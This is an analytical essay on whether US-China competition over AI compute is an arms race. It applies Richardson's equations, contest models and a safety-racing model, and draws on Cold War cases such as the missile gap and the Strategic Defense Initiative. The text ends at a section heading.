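Electricity would matter much more if chips became plentiful. Chinese companies could then fill new data centres faster than American companies, which already have trouble getting enough power. OpenAI's "electron gap" is therefore a more plausible worry for the 2030s than for 2026. China's electricity advantage would matter sooner if delays to grid connections left many American chips idle.

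### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Supporters of the controls can point to the gap in production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030, because the controls limit both the quality of its chips and the number it can make. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Power is unlikely to explain the difference, because Inner Mongolia has some of China's cheapest electricity.

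Critics such as Jensen Huang think the controls give the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding it was "a disservice to our country". Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* predict that Chinese companies will soon have almost all of that market.

A 90 percent share is a poor guide to how much compute China has, because if Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei's share rises even if it makes no more chips. The share does bring Chinese chipmakers more revenue, more engineers who write software for their chips, and more practice at fixing faults. The controls could therefore leave China with less compute this decade and a stronger chip industry in the next. People who disagree about the controls often differ over which of these effects matters more, and anyone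 who expects self-improving AI within a few years will care mostly about this decade.

Beijing restricted imports of the H200 even when Washington allowed sales, which weakens Huang's case. Selling American chips can keep China dependent only if China buys them. Beijing had also set up the Big Fund years before the October 2022 export controls. American controls may have made the drive for self-reliance more urgent, but by 2026 lifting them would not have ended it.

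The controls may also have changed how Chinese researchers work. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, studied policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies that developers make of a project to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 for projects linked to China, or about one more fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models and making inference more efficient.

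The paper presents these as associations, and other events could explain part of them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 five days after the diffusion framework appeared in January 2025. Either release could have made Chinese developers more interested in open models. Forks also measure interest rather than quality. The shift in research is more relevant to scarcity, although American labs can also use the methods Chinese labs publish.

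Chip scarcity has set Chinese models back less than the gap in chips would suggest. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months, and blames export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and American efforts to stop labs from training on other models' answers. Until now the leading Chinese labs could rent American chips abroad, so the lag partly reflects a large loophole in the controls. The November rule will be a better test, though existing data centres don't need licences until February and new models take months to train. If the rule has held and the lag is still three or four months at the end of 2027, Chinese labs will have shown that they can keep up using much less compute than Washington thinks they need.

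## Whether one country's spending drives the other's

Chip shortages limit what Chinese subsidies can buy, but the subsidies could still feed an arms race if the United States spends more because of them and China then responds. If American companies are building data centres for other reasons, Chinese public money changes little. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson pioneered a way to express this difference mathematically, and researchers still start from his two equations when they study arms races.

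### Richardson's model

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations for the arms of two rival countries. If x is American spending on compute and y is Chinese spending, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which American spending changes. The term ky is the reaction to China, so a larger k means that the United States adds more for each dollar China spends. The term ax is restraint, which Richardson called fatigue, because spending becomes harder to increase as it grows. The constant g, which he called grievance, is the pressure to spend that would exist even if the rival spent nothing. For AI, g also has to include ordinary commercial demand. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding constants for China.

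Spending comes to rest when neither country's spending is changing. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a lecture from Florida State University, gives the solution:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

The two countries' spending settles at this point only if ab exceeds kl, that is, if the product of their restraint coefficients is larger than the product of their reaction coefficients. If kl is larger and both countries have some grievance, each increase provokes a bigger one and spending grows exponentially.

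One way to represent a Chinese subsidy is as a fall in b, because public money makes cost less of a restraint. For illustration, suppose that a is 1, k and l are 0.5, and g and h are 1.

| Case | United States settles at | China settles at |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy (b = 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Subsidy (b = 0.5) | 4 | 6 |
| Larger subsidy (b = 0.25) | no resting point | no resting point |
| Subsidy (b = 0.5), but the US does not react (k = 0) | 1 | 3 |
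| Subsidy (b = 0.5), but chips limit China to 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

When b falls from 1 to 0.5, China starts to spend more. American spending doesn't change at first, because China's is still 2, but it rises once China's does. If American spending had stayed at 2, China's would have stopped at 4. The feedback between them adds another 2 to each country's spending. When b reaches 0.25, ab equals kl and spending grows without limit, eventually by 0.6 per period in the United States and 1.2 in China. With any larger subsidy, the growth accelerates.

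The last two rows matter most for AI. If the United States does not react, it stays at 1 however much Beijing spends. If a shortage of chips holds China at 2.5, the United States stops at 0.5 × 2.5 + 1, or 2.25, and a larger subsidy makes no difference. The subsidy's effect therefore depends at least as much on the American reaction and the supply of chips as on its size.

Richardson wrote that his equations only describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith adds that the coefficients a and b could measure fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or how fast a government moves towards a target it has already chosen. A subsidy might also be part of China's reaction to the United States, in which case it belongs in l.

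The outcome also depends on what each country reacts to. Richardson considered a version in which each responds to the gap between the two, so that ky becomes k(y − x). Spending always stabilises in that version, and he thought it inadequate on its own because arms races do occur. With the same illustrative numbers, cutting b from 1 to 0.25 would raise American spending only from 1 to 1.43. A country that reacts this way slows down when it is ahead, and the United States is investing almost six times as much as China.

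A country determined to keep a fixed lead would do the opposite. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. If Washington insisted on keeping its sixfold lead in compute, it would have to spend another $60 billion for every extra $10 billion China spent. Moolenaar's demand for "a decisive lead" is much vaguer than the British rule, but closer to it than to either of Richardson's versions.

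### A contest for a prize

Richardson's countries react without calculating. Economists often use a different model, the Tullock contest, in which each side works out how much effort is worth making. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total effort. If the United States makes effort x1 at a cost of c1 per unit, and China makes effort x2 at c2 per unit, the American gain is

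V × x1 / (x1 + x2) − c1 × x1

The United States adds effort until one more unit brings in just what it costs, which happens when V × x2 / (x1 + x2)² = c1. China does the same, so V × x1 / (x1 + x2)² = c2. Adding the two conditions gives a total effort of V / (c1 + c2). Dividing one by the other shows that the American share is c2 / (c1 + c2). Together they give

x1 = V × c2 / (c1 + c2)²

Suppose that American effort costs 1 per unit and Chinese effort costs 2 before any subsidy.

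| China's cost per unit (c2) | American effort | Chinese effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222V | 0.111V |
| 1 | 0.25V | 0.25V |
| 0.5 | 0.222V | 0.444V |
| 0.25 | 0.16V | 0.64V |

A leader facing a weak rival can win most of the prize with little effort. As the rival catches up, extra effort becomes more worthwhile, so a subsidy that brings China's cost down from 2 to 1 raises American effort by an eighth. Once China has the lower cost, each extra unit of American effort wins back less than before, so the United States cuts its effort. This contradicts the usual assumption among American politicians that the more Beijing subsidises compute, the more the United States will have to spend.

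The size of the predicted American response depends on which cost estimate is used. ChinaTalk compared two data centres and estimated that a unit of computing costs about a third more in China than in the US. With that gap, a subsidy that made Chinese costs equal to American ones would raise American effort by only 2 percent, and halving the Chinese electricity bill would raise it by 0.3 percent. At Epoch AI's chip prices, a dollar buys 3.4 times as much low-precision computing from Nvidia as from Huawei. A subsidy that closed that gap would raise American effort by 42 percent, but China is far from closing it.

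Both sides' efforts are proportional to V, the value of the prize. If talk of permanent dominance persuades both governments that the prize is worth 50% more, both will increase their effort by 50%, even if subsidies do not change. The model also assumes that the prize is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. That assumption fits a contest for military superiority better than a market that grows as AI gets cheaper.

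### Cutting safety instead of raising spending

A country can also respond to a rival by taking less care over safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

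Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by a margin d. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and the rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower overtakes if s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep s at or below d/e to stay in front.

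In the report's model, if enmity is 0.5, a leader who is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent. So subsidies that helped China catch up could make AI more dangerous even if neither country spent more in response. In the model, more teams, more enmity and better knowledge of one another's capabilities can also add to the danger.

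A longer lead leaves more room for safety, which is one of the better arguments for keeping chips from China. But the argument assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, and leads in AI have been short so far. The follower in the model could also be American, and a subsidy in Hohhot doesn't shorten an American lab's lead if its closest rival is another American lab.

Governments can also lower safety by dropping rules, which Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and warned in the same speech about authoritarian regimes using AI. In May, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose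 the race to China, but it did not become law.

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but disputes three assumptions behind deregulation: that a lead gained by moving faster will last, that regulation slows companies significantly, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. If a lead can shrink that quickly, Abiri argues, it makes little sense to give up safety rules for it. Weaker rules also leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, whichever country is ahead.

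Rendall and colleagues likewise warn of a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and their regulation. Deregulation costs a government almost nothing, so it could be a more common response to China than public spending. It is hard to know how much deregulation is a response to China, because AI companies had reasons to oppose regulation before DeepSeek existed. Many already wanted less of it, and China gave them a better argument.

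### Did the superpowers react to each other?

Richardson tested his model on the years before the First World War. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. Under his equations, if the two alliances were similar enough to share coefficients, the yearly increase would rise linearly with the total. It did, from £5.6 million in the first year to £50.3 million in the last, and he called the fit "marvelously good".

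He had only four data points to fit. A deeper problem, according to Smith, is that different causes can produce the same curve. Arms manufacturers and ambitious generals in each country, or a shared fear of a third country, could make both budgets grow exponentially even if neither country was reacting to the other.

Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, said in a September 1967 speech that American and Soviet actions "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels an arms race (quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

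Statisticians found it surprisingly hard to confirm that one country's arms spending drives the other's. Most of the research that Aboughoushe reviewed in *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis* (1992) suggested that domestic forces had overwhelmingly driven both countries' arms purchases. Smith reports that most later surveys also found little evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

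Two studies from the 1980s did find a connection between the superpowers' military spending. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, replaced the usual Soviet figures with a new measure of what Americans believed the Soviet Union was spending. They concluded that the United States reacted to those estimates, and that this reaction caused a very substantial part of the rise in American military spending after 1978. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, allowed each country's spending to depend on the past values of both, together with diplomatic hostility and the size of the American economy. They found a single, stable system in which each side anticipated the other. After a shock, both countries' spending rose and fell in cycles, which were shorter in the United States.

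Aboughoushe thought that others had used totals that were too broad. Generals match one weapon against another, so he tested types of nuclear warhead separately. He found that the United States and the Soviet Union reacted to each other's submarine warheads between 1972 and 1987, and reacted strongly, though unequally, to each other's land-based missile warheads between 1960 and 1971. When he combined all strategic warheads, he found no reaction. If he is right, comparing total AI investment in the United States and China could miss a real arms race in one part of it, such as chipmaking.

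The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, argues that American restraint in nuclear weapons did not bring Soviet restraint, and that the Soviet Union sometimes did not react to American actions. This counts against McNamara's claim that a reaction necessarily follows, but even occasional reactions can be expensive.

We can learn little from these studies about the size of k or l for compute. The most useful is Ostrom and Marra's, which found a clear result by looking at what Americans thought the Soviet Union was spending. Washington can likewise respond only to the subsidies it thinks China is providing, which may leave out real ones or include some that don't exist.

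### The missile gap

The best-known case of arming against an overestimate began with Sputnik. In December 1957, two months after the launch, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut the number to 10 to 25, still somewhat high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two Soviet missiles in place at the end of 1960, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four.

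The agencies had good evidence from Soviet test flights that the missile worked, but almost none about how many the Soviet Union was making. They decided that missiles might have been deployed even without firm evidence of it. Kuiken's advice to assume that China might surprise America at any time follows the same reasoning. The agencies also assumed that a government able to build missiles quickly would do so, but Moscow had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

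People in both countries benefited from the mistake. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

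As president, Kennedy backed the Minuteman missile, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on Polaris submarines, according to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). McNamara conceded that year that the build-up had been "necessitated by a lack of accurate information", as quoted by the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. In a later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he said it was clear with hindsight that the United States had been ahead all along.

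The overestimate cannot explain the whole build-up, because the United States kept building after the agencies corrected it in 1961. McNamara's reason was that the Soviet Union had the technology and factories to expand its force, and that security depended on preparing for the "worst plausible case". A government that plans this way reacts to what its rival could do, so better information about what the rival has done only partly reassures it.

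American officials misjudged the Soviet economy at about the same time. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, warned in 1959 that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for a decade and dangerously narrow the American lead. By January 1964 the CIA had found that Soviet economic growth had dropped below 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963, as *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* reports. Kennedy had responded partly with modest measures to stimulate the American economy, which were useful to Americans whether or not the Soviet Union was catching up. Unneeded missiles have no such benefit, and data centres are somewhere in between, since companies can sell their capacity if the threat proves smaller than expected.

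Someone could make a similar mistake about Chinese compute by treating the draft plan for 2 trillion yuan as money already spent, adding it to the 4 trillion yuan that officials expect from all sources, or counting idle data centres as working ones. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show how many of its chips are in use or what they are calculating.

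Observers can also underestimate a rival, as American investors did with DeepSeek before R1. Correcting a mistaken estimate can therefore increase alarm as well as reduce it.

### Why American companies invest

The timing of American investment decisions suggests that companies were responding more to customers and domestic rivals than to China. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital expenditure from $32.3 billion in 2023 to $52.5 billion in 2024, before many Americans had heard of DeepSeek. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Meta announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, three days before Nvidia's shares fell sharply. In early February Alphabet and Amazon said they planned to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion respectively. Companies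 need months to plan budgets of this size, so R1 can have had little influence on them.

Meta did raise its spending forecast that April, to between $64 billion and $72 billion. It told investors that it was building more data-centre capacity for AI and that hardware would cost more than expected.

US technology companies mostly explain their AI spending to shareholders by citing customer demand and competition with one another. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. In February 2025 Alphabet's finance chief said the company had ended 2024 with more demand for its cloud services than it could meet. Microsoft's 2024 annual report added OpenAI, its own partner, to a list of AI competitors that already included Amazon, Google and Meta.

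The same companies describe their spending differently when they address the government. Microsoft made its 3 January announcement in an essay on American policy that warned China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips. OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate at the White House the day after R1's release. They planned to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years and promised that the project would help protect national security. Construction at the first site, in Texas, had begun in 2024, before R1's release.

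Companies' statements to investors are better evidence of their motives than their warnings about China, because companies can be sued for misleading shareholders, and the warnings might help them get permits. The statements are still imperfect evidence, since executives could believe that they are defending American leadership but leave it out of a quarterly report because shareholders care about profits.

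Rhodium Group's figures show that the companies' finances might restrain this investment. The free cash flow (cash left after running costs and investment) of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The five companies raised a net $163 billion from debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in the whole of 2025. In Richardson's model, much of the American restraint, *a*, now comes from lenders and shareholders. If they become unwilling to fund the investment, American spending will drop whatever China does.

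For companies, k could even be negative, because American labs that lose customers to cheap Chinese models have less money for chips. Investors seem to have expected lower spending on chips when they sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025. But Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argued at the time that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. American spending kept growing, which supports his argument, though it doesn't show that R1 caused any of the growth.

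The US government's own spending is more closely tied to competition with China. When President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, the White House listed its aims as lowering costs, creating jobs, strengthening supply chains and countering China. By then, China had been investing in chipmakers through the Big Fund for eight years. In November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in science. The order described a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project.

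The CHIPS and Science Act's $39 billion of incentives for chip factories, spread over several years, is less than 5 percent of private American data-centre investment in 2026. The larger American subsidies for compute were introduced for domestic reasons. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers at once, restoring a 2017 tax break for nearly all business equipment. Virginia adopted its sales-tax exemption more than a decade before ChatGPT, to attract data centres that might have gone to other states.

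### Whether Chinese subsidies followed American controls

Beijing was supporting chips and data centres before the United States restricted sales of AI chips. The order of the main moves is:

| Date | Country | Move |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | China | Sets up the Big Fund, with 138.7 billion yuan in its first round |
| May 2019 | United States | Restricts sales of American technology to Huawei |
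| October 2019 | China | Starts the Big Fund's second round, 204 billion yuan |
| February 2022 | China | Launches East Data, West Computing |
| August 2022 | United States | Passes the CHIPS and Science Act |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | United States | Extends the limits to chips such as the H800 |
| May 2024 | China | Starts the Big Fund's third round, 344 billion yuan |
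| November 2025 | China | Requires domestic chips in new state-funded data centres |

American controls probably affected the size and purpose of the Big Fund's third round more than its date. The second and third rounds both followed American restrictions, which looks like a reaction, but the rounds also came roughly five years apart, as they might if officials simply refilled the fund when its money ran low. The amounts are stronger evidence of a reaction, because the second round was 47 percent larger than the first and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The third round also put more emphasis on AI chips and the machines to make them.

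East Data, West Computing came almost eight months before the first US controls on AI chips, and one of its aims was to develop China's poorer western provinces. The United States justified the 2022 controls by citing the use of advanced chips in surveillance and for military purposes such as weapons design. It did not present them as a response to cheap Chinese compute.

Some of the newer subsidies are easier to trace to US export controls. When the Financial Times reported on computing vouchers in 2024, Chinese start-ups were struggling with a shortage of Nvidia chips that the controls had made worse. China would also have had much less reason to offer the 2025 electricity discount for data centres using Chinese chips if it had had unlimited access to Nvidia's, though Beijing's own import limits also restricted that access. On 25 April 2025, less than three weeks after Washington began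 to require licences for the H20, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, including its chips and basic software. Xi had been calling for self-reliance in technology for years, so the speech is stronger evidence of urgency than of a new aim.

None of these moves was a response to American spending. Private Chinese investment doesn't seem to follow American spending either, but it does rise when more chips are available. Tencent's capital expenditure trended lower in 2025, while American companies were spending more than ever, and Rhodium Group attributes this to difficulty in getting AI chips. Chinese AI investment grew 33 percent in 2025 and was expected to grow 103 percent in 2026, as SMIC supplied more domestic chips and access to the H200 seemed to be easing.

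The two countries therefore react to each other most clearly over the supply of chips, much as Aboughoushe found reactions over particular warheads but not over the total. Washington restricted chips, and Beijing put more money into making them. After Moonshot's new model drew attention to Chinese companies' use of rented American chips, Washington restricted such rentals too.

Richardson's equations have no term for one country blocking the other's purchases, but the earlier numbers can illustrate the possible effects. Export controls limit China's spending to what its chip supply allows, but they may also add to its grievance, h. Suppose h rises from 1 to 2 and b stays at 1. As long as chips limit China to 2.5, the United States still stops at 2.25. Once China can make all the chips it wants, the United States settles at 2.67 and China at 3.33. Without the controls and the added grievance,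 each would have settled at 2. How much grievance the controls have really added is uncertain, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. If they have added a lot, they are holding spending down this decade but making the race larger in the next.

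## Whether China could overspend as the Soviet Union did

If American restrictions push Beijing to spend more on chips, that spending might eventually hurt China more than the United States. This idea gets some support from a popular account of the Cold War, in which Washington made the arms race so expensive in the 1980s that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up. Whether the same could happen to China depends on whether that account is accurate and on how compute differs from missiles.

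### The case that the arms race broke the Soviet Union

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union maintained armed forces comparable to those of the United States, although its economy was only about half as large. President Reagan raised American defence spending, and on 23 March 1983 he proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, which researched ways to destroy missiles in flight, including weapons in space.

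SDI never produced a working shield, but some people credit it with ending the Cold War because it moved the competition into computers, sensors and lasers, where the United States was well ahead. In this view, which Podvig describes and disputes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet leaders realised that their economy could not sustain another technological race, so they sought concessions and eventually accepted defeat.

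There is evidence that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme, contributed to the Soviet Union's end. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in its nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit missile defence. American electronics also alarmed Soviet generals. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) quote General Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, who recalled a plan for a "big leap" in microelectronics on the scale of the Soviet nuclear programme. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8.7 million. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme had played some role in the Soviet Union's end.

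### Cost-imposing strategy

A cost-imposing strategy aims to make a rival spend more than it can afford, or spend its money badly. Its best-known advocate was Andrew Marshall, who argued in a 1972 report for the RAND Corporation that the United States should compete where it had an advantage and steer Soviet money towards less dangerous uses. Marshall then ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. The standard example is the American bomber force, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to spend heavily on air defences along its long borders instead of on weapons that could attack the United States. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, adopted the approach in 1986 under the name "competitive strategies".

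The Reagan administration was less consistent about trying to drive up Soviet military spending than the popular account implies. A national security directive of May 1982 aimed to make the Soviet Union bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings, but it also aimed to encourage restraint in Soviet military spending.

Whether such a strategy works is partly arithmetic. Suppose the United States spends A on a weapon, its rival spends B to counter it, and the two economies produce Y1 and Y2 a year. The contest takes a larger share of the rival's output if

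B / A > Y2 / Y1

The CIA put Soviet output at 49 percent of American output in 1960. At that ratio, the strategy favoured the United States only if each American dollar forced the Soviet Union to spend more than 49 cents.

Missile defence did badly on this test. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, Noren describes Pentagon studies from the 1960s that used the agency's figures. For each dollar the Soviet Union added to its attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend $3 on defences to protect 70 percent of its industry, $2 to protect 60 percent or $1 to protect 40 percent. Protecting 70 percent would have burdened the American economy more than the Soviet one. The burdens would have been about equal at 60 percent, and the Soviet burden would have been heavier only at 40 percent.

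In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan on arms control, made it a condition of deploying SDI that adding to the defence should cost less than adding enough missiles to overcome it.

### How much the Soviet Union spent

In spring 1989, officials and analysts gave very different figures for the Soviet defence burden, meaning military spending as a share of national output. *The Embattled Soviet Economy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989) reported four of them.

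| Who gave the estimate | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|
| Dmitri Yazov, Soviet defence minister (March) | 3% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leader (30 May) | 9% |
| CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (April) | 15–17% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group (May) | 23–25% |

The figures differ partly because they cover different spending. The Soviet defence budget that Yazov relied on left out most weapons purchases and research. The Committee on the Present Danger included those, along with pensions, parts of the space programme, and the bunkers and communications for running a war. Yazov had a reason to prefer a low figure, and the committee, which had campaigned for higher American defence spending, had a reason to prefer a high one.

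Prices caused more trouble because Soviet officials set them, so the rouble price of a tank was a poor guide to the steel and labour that went into it. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from under 8 percent of output to between 11 and 13 percent. About 90 percent of the increase in its rouble figures came from a better understanding of prices and costs, and the agency did not think the Soviet forces were any larger than before.

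Analysts also disagreed about the size of the Soviet economy. Charles Wolf, an economist at RAND, believed that Soviet output was at most 30 percent of American output, far below the CIA's estimate of about 50 percent. Analysts who agreed on Soviet military spending could therefore still disagree about the defence burden, which is that spending as a share of output. If American output is 100, the CIA's estimate puts Soviet output at 50, and a burden of 15 percent is 7.5. If Soviet output was only 30, the same 7.5 is 25 percent of it, which is close to Wolf's own estimate of the burden.

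Even an accurate percentage might not have measured what defence cost Soviet citizens. The CIA economist Greenslade argued in *The Many Burdens of Defense in the Soviet Union* that the proper measure is opportunity cost, the value of what a country gives up. In a competitive market, a good's price is about the same as its opportunity cost. If a gun costs $10, the labour and steel in it could have made about $10 worth of butter or wrenches. But Soviet ministries allocated resources by command, and a missile factory could not easily become a shoe factory. At American prices, moving half of Soviet defence spending to consumers would have raised consumption by more than 11 percent. At rouble prices, it would have raised consumption by less than 6 percent, and Greenslade suspected that even this was too high.

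But the Soviet military's share of some resources was far larger than its share of output. According to one figure circulating at the time, military work made up about three quarters of all Soviet research and development.

### Whether American pressure raised the bill

The trend in Soviet military spending is evidence against the popular account that American policy drove the Soviet Union to ruin, which implies that spending rose sharply as the American build-up gathered pace. The CIA found that spending had risen fastest in the 1960s. According to Noren, growth slowed in the early 1970s, and spending on new weapons stayed roughly flat from 1975 to 1984. Measured in constant prices, defence took 24 percent of Soviet output in 1951, 14 percent in 1959 and between 14 and 16 percent every year from 1960 to 1990.

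Until 1982, CIA analysts kept reporting that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. When they lowered the estimate in 1983, senior officials at the agency and the Pentagon resisted because Reagan's build-up was under way. As with the missile gap, the United States had been arming partly against an overestimate.

Flat weapons spending could be a sign of an economy in trouble. The CIA considered production delays and shortages of energy and raw materials as explanations. An unpublished draft concluded that Soviet planners had probably built the slower growth into their five-year plan for 1976 to 1980. Either way, spending levelled off years before Reagan took office.

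Soviet military spending grew faster between 1985 and 1987, with most of the surge in aircraft and missiles. Noren leaves open how much the American build-up contributed. The surge is the best evidence in the spending figures for the popular account, but it lasted only three years, and Gorbachev then cut weapons purchases sharply.

The Soviet economy had started to slow long before. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* reports that CIA analysts at first blamed military spending, but had dropped that explanation by 1970. Their figures at the time showed that the economy had grown fast in the 1950s, when the defence burden was high, and slowed after the burden fell. One analyst called the defence explanation a "bugaboo". Investment's share of output had also risen, from 23 percent in the late 1950s to 27 percent in 1969, so investment had not suffered.

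The deeper problem was that each additional machine produced less. Economists measure this with total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. By one estimate, it grew 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, 0.8 percent in the 1960s and 0.1 percent in the 1970s, then shrank 0.2 percent a year between 1980 and 1987.

A rough calculation shows that extra defence spending could have added only a little to the Soviet slowdown. If American pressure had made the Soviet Union move 1 percent of its output from investment to weapons, and its capital stock was worth three years' output, capital would have grown a third of a percentage point more slowly each year. If 1 percent more capital raises output by 0.25 percent, as in one of the CIA's illustrations, economic growth would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Growth actually fell by about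 three points, from 5 percent a year before 1975 to 2 percent in the 1980s. The calculation leaves out the loss to civilian industry of engineers kept by the military, which may have mattered more than the money.

### What Moscow did about Star Wars

Podvig worked from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The papers show that Moscow at first responded in kind. On 15 July 1985 it approved two large programmes, one for ground-based defences and one for space weapons, to develop the technology for a missile shield by 1995 in case it needed one. It did not commit to building the shield.

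Many of the projects already existed. The Soviet defence industry saw SDI as a chance to get more money, and it bundled nearly every rocket and satellite it was developing into the space programme, including the Mir space station. The total cost of the two programmes was therefore higher than the cost of responding to SDI.

Soviet scientists were sceptical from the start. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely to be ready for deployment before about 2000. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched Skif-DM, a test craft for an orbiting laser, after removing most of its weapons experiments to avoid upsetting arms-control talks. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

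By then Moscow had found a cheaper way to counter SDI. In July 1987 its Defence Council considered a set of countermeasures that mostly used proven technology. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, rotate the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot, or add decoys. They also studied giving one large missile eight separate second stages, so that a defence would face eight targets soon after launch instead of one. The Soviet Union didn't deploy any of them, but its leaders were more willing to cut their missile force because they knew they could. At the Washington summit later that year they effectively dropped their objections to SDI.

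Podvig (2013) adds that SDI was supposed to convince Moscow that more missiles were pointless, but instead prompted several new missile projects. It therefore imposed some costs on the Soviet Union, but these were modest and short-lived. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI before ending it in 1993.

Archival documents about rocket engines cannot show how much Gorbachev privately feared American technology, and Podvig accepts that Soviet leaders were extremely concerned about the burden of military spending. But the documents contradict the claim that SDI left them with no affordable response.

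### Economic strain and the end of the Soviet Union

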